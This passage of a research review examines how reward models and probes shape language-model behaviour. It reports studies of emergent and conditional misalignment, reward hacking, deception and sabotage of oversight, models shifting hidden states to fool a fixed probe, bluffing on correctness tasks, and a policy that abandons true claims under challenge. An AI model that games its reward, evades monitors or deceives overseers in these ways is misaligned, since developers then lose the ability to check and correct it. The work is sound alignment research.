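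Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's co-authors, commented that the basic point was already in their paper. Some of the disagreement is about words. Turner objects to calling reward an objective at all, and van Merwijk answers that the paper's account of deception makes sense only if training strengthens computations that already exist.

Hubinger and colleagues differ from Turner about where long training leads. They expect a policy trained for long enough on varied tasks to act as the training objective demands, whether it shares that objective or only pretends to. Turner expects a capable agent to end up pursuing something that merely accompanied reward, and then to avoid having that goal changed. They also differ on how much a perfect readout would matter. For Hubinger and colleagues, it would solve one of two problems, leaving the policy's own objective. Turner advises developers to stop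 looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and to ask which computations each reward strengthens. Neither side thinks that high scores in training show what goals a policy has.

### Stopping early or carrying on

If longer training makes a policy's aims match a flawed score more closely, developers could stop before the policy picks up the flaws. Suppose the two-strength policy is trained on the readout with weights of 0.90 and 1.30, one prompt in a hundred is awkward, and pretraining left the policy honest, with u_c = 2 and u_a = 0. By the time it is right on 99 percent of ordinary prompts, it still answers 88 percent of awkward ones honestly, the same as at the start. If training continues for about 60 times as long, that share falls to 50 percent, and after about 120 times as long it is 12 percent.

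Early stopping preserved honesty here because the policy was already honest, and it would have preserved approval-seeking in a policy that started out that way.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes this trade-off for a hypothetical AI whose learning resembles the brain's. One learning process updates its beliefs, and another updates its desires to match a reward function. If the second process runs too long, the AI learns to exploit the reward function's errors. If it stops too soon, the AI keeps whatever desires it picked up first, which may depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

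A capable AI might also stop the process by avoiding experiences that would change its desires, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become a person who craves them. This would be good if the AI's desires were already what the developers wanted, and bad otherwise.

Byrnes doubts that ordinary early stopping would work. Wentworth hoped that a learner would find human values before it found a detailed model of the people giving feedback, but Byrnes asks why the desire that developers want should be the simpler one. He suspects that an AI would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people are visibly annoyed when they catch it. In that case, training would go wrong from the first update. This is plausible for an AI that learns its desires from scratch, but both ideas already appeared many times in a pretrained policy's training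 data.

Ending the policy's training on the readout would create a further problem, even if the readout were perfect. Concepts such as honesty or human flourishing are bundles of associations that may no longer go together in situations unlike any before. Byrnes thinks people settle such cases by consulting their social instincts, which an AI would lack. Addressing Millidge directly, he argues that even if a language model judges a strange science-fiction scenario sensibly, this is a weak test, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. One commenter replied that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, already reasons in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from pretraining and later training. The disagreement is partly about which situations count as new.

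Byrnes considers the usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting policy mostly unrelated to his subject, because the penalty restrains behaviour and he is concerned with desires. Behaviour and desires are hard to separate in a language model trained on whole responses, so his argument applies there only by analogy.

### Personas that training strengthens

Researchers cannot yet determine a policy's motive from its weights, but they can test which broader changes come with a narrow reward. The clearest examples come from training on deliberately bad behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

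*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing at OpenAI in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

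Their reinforcement learning experiment is the most relevant to reward models. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using a language model grader that gave high marks to inaccurate answers in one of four subjects. From those marks alone, the model became broadly misaligned in many of the runs, and a version without safety training became more misaligned. In their written reasoning, the misaligned models sometimes described themselves as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

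To look for that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's hidden states over pretraining text, which gave about 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 that became most active after training on bad answers, then added each one's direction to the original model's hidden state to see which made it misbehave. Ten features stood out, and the strongest, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its change in activity also separated every misaligned model in their set from every aligned one.

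The proposed explanation is that pretraining gives a model many personas, and strengthening one that gives bad advice is an easy way to fit the training data. This also strengthens the persona's other traits.

On this evidence, the optimists are right that training can select a concept the model already has, even with only one number per response. Narrow training could also reduce misalignment. After 35 small steps on secure code, misalignment in the insecure-code model fell to 0.1 percent on the researchers' test questions, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. Sceptics can point out that the grader rewarded wrong answers in one subject, not bank robbery, but training strengthened something much broader.

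How far this applies to an ordinary readout depends on how often its errors reward bad behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad. In a more realistic test, models trained to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on the main misalignment questions, but deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. So a reward that favours cheating seems to do milder and more specific damage than one that favours bad advice in general.

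*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the feature analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting the features returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text related to the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

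These findings support Barnett's side on some points and Yudkowsky's on others. Pretraining text contains both human values and villains, and a policy can learn to imitate either. It is harder to say whether imitation amounts to caring. A persona that stayed the same in every situation would be hard to distinguish from a motive, so it matters a good deal how stable personas are.

### The same responses under different prompts

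In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a policy can show one persona on standard tests and another when the prompt resembles its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip.

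Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation gave stronger results. With 20 percent insecure code, misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1. It rose to 22.3 and 31.2 percent, respectively, when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string.

Later good training did not fully remove the effect either. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. That is still rare, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a little good training greatly reduces misalignment. But the tests that showed a return to normal used only ordinary prompts.

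Changing the prompt can also change what a model learns from training, even when the responses stay the same. Betley and colleagues included a version of the insecure-code data in which users asked for the flawed code for legitimate purposes, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on it seemed fine, and the researchers suggested this was because the request gave a reason for the bad code other than malice. Developers now use this idea in inoculation prompting, where the training prompt asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour so that the model does not learn it as a general disposition.

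The size of a training update suggests why this can work. In the simplest case, a training example pushes the model towards a response with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that response. If the prompt raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the push is one-ninth as strong. Dubiński and colleagues varied how unlikely the training responses were for two open models and found that less likely responses led to more conditional misalignment, as this reasoning predicts.

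However, inoculated models could still give misaligned answers under some prompts. When Dubiński and colleagues retested the educational data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when questions had a similar classroom framing, although GPT-4o hardly changed. They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. It then behaved normally with no system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when told to be a truth-seeking AI or a direct, honest assistant. Those prompts had no such effect on the original model.

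In another test, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31 percent of responses when the prompt used the distinctive format of those answers. When training included an inoculation prompt about role-playing an unexpected character, seven of ten models made the claim at most 1 percent of the time. Restoring that prompt after training raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, and even instructions never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona much more cleanly, so the result depends heavily on the wording.

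The educational data matter most for the dispute about readouts. Training on the same insecure code produced a broadly malicious model or an apparently normal one, depending on what the user had asked for in the training examples. If a reward model gave both cases the same high score, that score would not determine which model developers got.

All of these tests used supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses, whereas RLHF trains the policy on responses it writes itself. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When given the same prompt at test time, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent for a model trained on another model's wrong answers. Related prompts, including one with the opposite meaning, produced no misaligned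 answers. In a separate test, including the model's written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied Anthropic's production reinforcement learning and is the closest case to real deployment. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in that study, and that after further RLHF a model remained misaligned in some contexts but no longer in others.

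## Rewards aimed at a concept chosen by name

In an ordinary reward model, raters' choices set the readout direction, and developers learn afterwards what it rewards. If those choices cause the trouble, a reward should behave differently when developers name its target before training. Developers can describe the target in words and have a language model judge each response against that description. They can also collect clear examples of the concept, train a probe (a small classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input) on them, and use its output as the reward.

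### A judge with written criteria

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an influential early version. Developers wrote a list of principles, and a language model chose which of two responses better fit one of them. Anthropic then trained an ordinary reward model on these choices instead of human labels on harmlessness. By the earlier Bradley–Terry argument, such a reward model reproduces the language model's predictable mistakes as faithfully as it would reproduce people's.

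Many recent methods drop the reward model and train on the judge's verdicts directly. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason. A preference label collapses every consideration into one comparison, so it does not record which parts of a response were right. A rubric lists separate criteria, each with an importance weight a. The judge gives the response a mark s on each one, and the marks combine into a score, for instance as a weighted average:

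score = (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

For the user who is sure that 18 − 12 = 5, a rubric might give a weight of 100 to whether the answer is correct and 50 to whether the tone is friendly. Suppose the judge gives the honest response 95 and 60 out of 100, and the flattering one 5 and 95. The weighted average is 83 for the honest response and 35 for the flattering one. If the weights were 25 and 100, the honest response would score 67 and the flattering one 77. A developer could spot that mistake in the weights by reading the rubric, but a bad readout direction would be harder to spot because it is a list of 4,096 unlabelled numbers.

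*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes the most direct comparison with ordinary reward models. For each of 130,000 real user instructions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was shown responses of varying quality, listed the ways a response could fail, and wrote a checklist. The same model then scored pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy on every item, averaging its scores over 25 attempts. Short programs helped score items that code can verify, such as whether a certain word appears. The researchers trained the policy with direct preference optimisation to favour the higher-scoring response in each pair.

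They repeated the training with other ways of choosing the better response. Two used public reward models, a 27-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward and the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM. Another had the 72-billion-parameter judge give one overall score without a checklist. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a response meets the constraints in an instruction. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model judges which of two responses is better overall.

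| What chose the better response | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork-Reward | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge, one overall mark | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

(FollowBench shows how often a response met every constraint, and AlpacaEval is corrected for length.)

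Only the checklist improved the policy on all four tests. Skywork-Reward did best on the two tests of overall preference, which are closest to what its own labels measured, but it made the policy slightly worse at meeting every constraint. The same judge without a checklist lowered all four scores, so the judge being larger than either reward model cannot explain the checklist's success. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) likewise found that training with rubrics produced better models than training with a judge's single rating.

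In one example from the paper, the judge scored translations of a greeting into Spanish. Without a checklist, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95 and 0. Skywork-Reward easily distinguished the two, but it also scored two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense" 25 points apart.

The checklist scores were nevertheless worse at predicting preference labels. On the safety pairs in RewardBench they matched 71 percent of labels, compared with more than 90 percent for both reward models, and the researchers warn that their method does not replace safety training. Scores that agree better with raters are therefore not always more useful in training. Liu and Wang (2026) found the same in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, where they trained a model to write rubrics. Reinforcement learning made its rubrics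 agree better with preference labels but reduced their fidelity, and better agreement did not necessarily produce a better policy.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) controls for model size by comparing two judges built on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The one that used rubrics, with no training as a judge, averaged 82.6 on four public tests of judging, while a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs averaged 77.6. This supports Millidge's idea that a capable model already contains most of what it needs to judge well, though this study extracted it with a written rubric rather than a readout. The researchers had optimised the general instructions for writing rubrics, which limits the comparison. The scores also measure only judging, not the policies that either reward would produce.

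### What still chooses the direction for a judge

A criterion such as "is the response honest?" has an effect only through the judge's concept of honesty. The criterion is visible, but that concept is encoded in the judge's weights. Pretraining formed it, and later training, which for most chat models includes preference labels, may have shifted it. A judge that learned to please its users could plausibly interpret "helpful" as "pleasing".

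Whoever writes the criteria also makes choices, such as whether to look at sample responses first. Liu and Wang warn that criteria derived from sample responses inherit the peculiarities of those responses. But in the checklist experiment, the policy met every FollowBench constraint 75.3 percent of the time with checklists written after seeing sample responses, compared with 72.8 percent with checklists written from the instruction alone.

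Raters' preferences can still shape a reward through the choice of its criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which concerns models that generate images and other media, has a language model write five candidate rubrics for each labelled preference pair. A rubric that fails to reproduce the label is refined or dropped. If most raters like flattery, a rubric that rewards warmth towards the user will pass this test and one that requires correctness may fail it. The reward's target is then written in plain language, which makes it easier to inspect, but it still comes from the raters' preferences.

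A policy can also satisfy a checklist's wording without serving its purpose. In early experiments, the checklist policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. To correct this, the researchers added to every checklist a maximum-weight item requiring a direct response in a suitable tone. This is the same over-optimisation problem, caused by a gap in the criteria instead of an error in the readout.

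### A probe as the reward

A linear probe computes w·h + b, as a reward model's readout does. On a frozen backbone, the two can differ only in what their labels record. Developers can fit a probe to examples where they know the truth, including some where the truth is unwelcome.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, aims a reward at factual accuracy. The policy, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, writes long answers to questions on subjects such as law and medicine. One probe picks out each factual claim, and another estimates the chance that it is false. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the policy gets its text back in a separate context, with a note that the claim may be wrong. It must maintain, correct or retract the claim in a sentence or two.

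The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with access to web search. It checked nearly 5 million claims from Gemma's answers twice each, and the researchers kept a verdict only when both checks agreed. About 65 percent of the claims had support and 23 percent did not. Gemma then tried to correct or retract the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. Only 15 percent of the corrections fixed the error, but 69 percent of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

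The researchers trained two more probes on these grades, using about 490,000 corrections and 138,000 retractions. Each probe is a small attention network, more flexible than a linear readout, that predicts Gemini's grade from the hidden states of a frozen copy of Gemma. The labels depend on the outcome of a search, not on whether a reader liked the claim. Gemma presumably wrote its false claims as fluently as its true ones, so the data should include many false claims that a hurried rater would approve.

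The reward combines the probes with a few rules that Gemma applies as a judge. An unreadable reply earns −0.2, and a vague one earns 0. Otherwise, a correction earns the probe's probability that the fix succeeded, capped at 0.95, or at 0.65 if the correction is not specific enough. A retraction earns its probe's probability, minus an adjustable penalty, multiplied by 0.65. With no penalty, a retraction that the probe rates at 0.9 earns about 0.59, so attempting a correction is rewarded more only if the probe is likely to rate it higher than 0.59. The penalty changes during training to keep the mix near 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

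Gemini's checks showed 58 percent fewer hallucinations when the trained policy ran with the monitoring probes, chose the best of 32 replies to each flag, and inserted that reply into its answer. Of this reduction, 10 points came from the policy making fewer false claims to begin with, 35 from the effect of the inserted replies on the rest of the answer, and 13 from the repairs themselves. The untrained model with the same monitor and insertions had about 31 percent fewer hallucinations, so training and best-of-32 selection together account for a little under half of the reduction.

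Prasad and colleagues checked for several ways of gaming the reward. The policy could have avoided errors by making fewer claims, but it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its scores on standard tests barely changed. In blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers 50.9 percent of the time, so their general quality seems unchanged.

According to the appendix, the monitor wrongly flags a little over one true claim per answer. Gemma maintained between 29 and 43 percent of those claims before training and essentially none after. The published rules give no reward for maintaining a true claim, so the policy learned to back down whenever the monitor challenged it. Backing down is usually correct, because about 88 percent of flags are right, and the overall figure counts each abandoned true claim as a new error. But a policy that abandons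 true claims when challenged has not fully learned factual accuracy, and this behaviour resembles the sycophancy that a truthful reward was supposed to prevent.

The evaluation used the same Gemini procedure that produced the training labels, so a consistent error by Gemini could raise the measured improvement without making the answers more accurate. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which offers some protection against this.

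### Comparisons with other rewards

In its nearest comparison, *Features as Rewards* tests the probes against Gemma as a judge. Gemma rated its own repairs from 1 to 10, and Prasad and colleagues used either those ratings or the probes to pick the best of 256 attempts. The probes picked a successful repair about 34 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the ratings. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's ratings hallucinated more, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment with the final method because of the cost. Gemma's hidden states evidently contained information about its errors that its ratings did not reflect. However, the probes had the advantage of training on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, which the judge did not have.

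The paper has no baseline trained on human preferences, and no published work seems to test a probe reward directly against an ordinary reward model on the same policy. The closest substitute is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which compares probes with direct preference optimisation. Both methods trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the same harmful and harmless responses. Probe training reduced harmful answers further at a given level of general ability and needed fewer examples. But the probe's gradient reaches the model's hidden states directly, so the two methods differ in more than their labels.

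The same researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model against dishonesty. They fitted the probes to examples in which a model had been instructed to deceive, so they knew which statements were lies. They then tested the trained model on prompts that press it to contradict its own stated beliefs. In one, the user claims to know that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed and asks for a forceful article with evidence. The original model wrote the article, while the trained model challenged the premise. Overall honesty scores rose on the 100-prompt test.

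Models trained against harmfulness rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them as innocent ones. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, which is what the probe rewarded, but a developer who named harmlessness as the target probably expected a refusal.

### Whether a probe survives training

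A policy can raise a probe's score by behaving better or by finding something the probe scores wrongly. The risk of the second depends on how the probe's signal reaches the policy.

Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy received only a score, as in ordinary RLHF, and could raise it only by changing its text. After training, the probes chose among replies about equally well whether they used hidden states from the frozen copy or from the trained policy.

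The harmfulness and honesty experiments passed the gradient through the probe into the model. The model could lower the score by moving its hidden state across the probe's boundary without changing its behaviour. When the probe stayed fixed, the model did this and continued to give harmful answers. When the researchers refitted the probe throughout training, behaviour improved, and a fresh probe fitted afterwards still detected the concept about as well as one fitted to the original model. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) gives one reason a policy might find weaknesses in a detector. Its lie detector mostly tracks whether a response is true but relies partly on incidental cues, and the researchers could construct by hand a valid response that exploited those cues.

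A fixed probe can lose accuracy even when no one trains against it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a coding reward cut a fixed probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports a milder failure in models that had learned to bluff on logic puzzles. A probe fitted before training still ranked a random true case above a random false one at least 92 percent of the time, but its original cutoff misclassified 55 to 98 percent of the false cases because training had shifted their hidden states. A reward that only ranks responses to one prompt might survive such a shift, but one that depends on a fixed threshold, like the monitor's 0.7, might not.

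A probe that stays accurate after training is weak evidence of robustness if the model barely changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) set aside four models trained by reinforcement learning for this reason, because their hidden states were almost identical to those of the original models. Prasad and colleagues' policy also stayed close to its starting point, so their good result may not extend to much heavier training. Bottman and Oblomkov cite more encouraging results for fixed probes when no gradient passes through them. They also cite evidence that probes for deception in general do much worse after training than probes for cheating on a particular task. A narrowly named concept may therefore be a safer target than a broad one.

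### What would remain without rater labels

With fallible raters, the two-feature readout put the flattering answer 0.41 points ahead on awkward pairs. Suppose instead that labellers who know the sums pick the correct answer 98 percent of the time on both ordinary and awkward pairs. Both log-odds are then ln(0.98 / 0.02), or 3.89, so the weight on correct is 3.89 and the weight on welcome is 0. In this example, changing only the labels removes the bias.

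Good labellers do not help if the awkward pairs are missing, because the labels then do not determine the split between correct and welcome, as with type A pairs alone. If welcome is the larger feature in the hidden state by 3 to 1, accurate labels make the readout more confident in the wrong feature, giving the correct answer a 4 percent chance of winning an awkward pair, compared with 40 percent under the fallible raters. The main practical advantage of naming a concept is that developers know which awkward cases to build, as the Qwen researchers did with prompts that press a model to lie.

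Some problems remain even when no rater or judge is involved. Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm exactly. They gave a reward of r for a confirmed failure and a smaller reward, b, for answering "correct", which no finite set of tests can prove. If the model finds a valid failure with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program gets p × r on average, while a bluff always gets b. Once the early effects of training have passed, the model should stay honest if p × r is greater than b. For a model with p = 0.735, r must be more than about 1.36 times b.

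No run above this threshold ended in persistent bluffing on any task tested, while most runs well below it did. Rewarding the honest answer too much caused the opposite error. At three times the break-even reward, two code models recognised only about half of the correct programs as correct, down from 74 and 80 percent before training. Each reward was tied to a named and mostly checkable outcome, but whether the model told the truth depended on the relative sizes of the rewards. Gemma seems to have given up true claims because of the same problem, since it earned rewards for correcting and retracting claims but not for maintaining them.

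These results suggest that rater labels account for much of the bias in ordinary readouts towards flattery and other things people like for the wrong reasons. Changing what the labels record can remove that bias, at least for concepts that someone can check. Labels account for much less of the trouble from incomplete criteria, badly set rewards and policies that search for weak points in the reward, all of which appeared in the experiments with named targets. A named target such as good advice would still depend on somebody's judgement, because even careful labellers disagree about it and no search can settle the matter.

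The size of each share is unknown because existing comparisons change several things at once. A cleaner experiment would train two readouts on the same frozen backbone and the same pairs, one using raters' choices as labels and the other using verified answers. It would then train a policy on each readout and test both policies on questions where the true answer is unwelcome.
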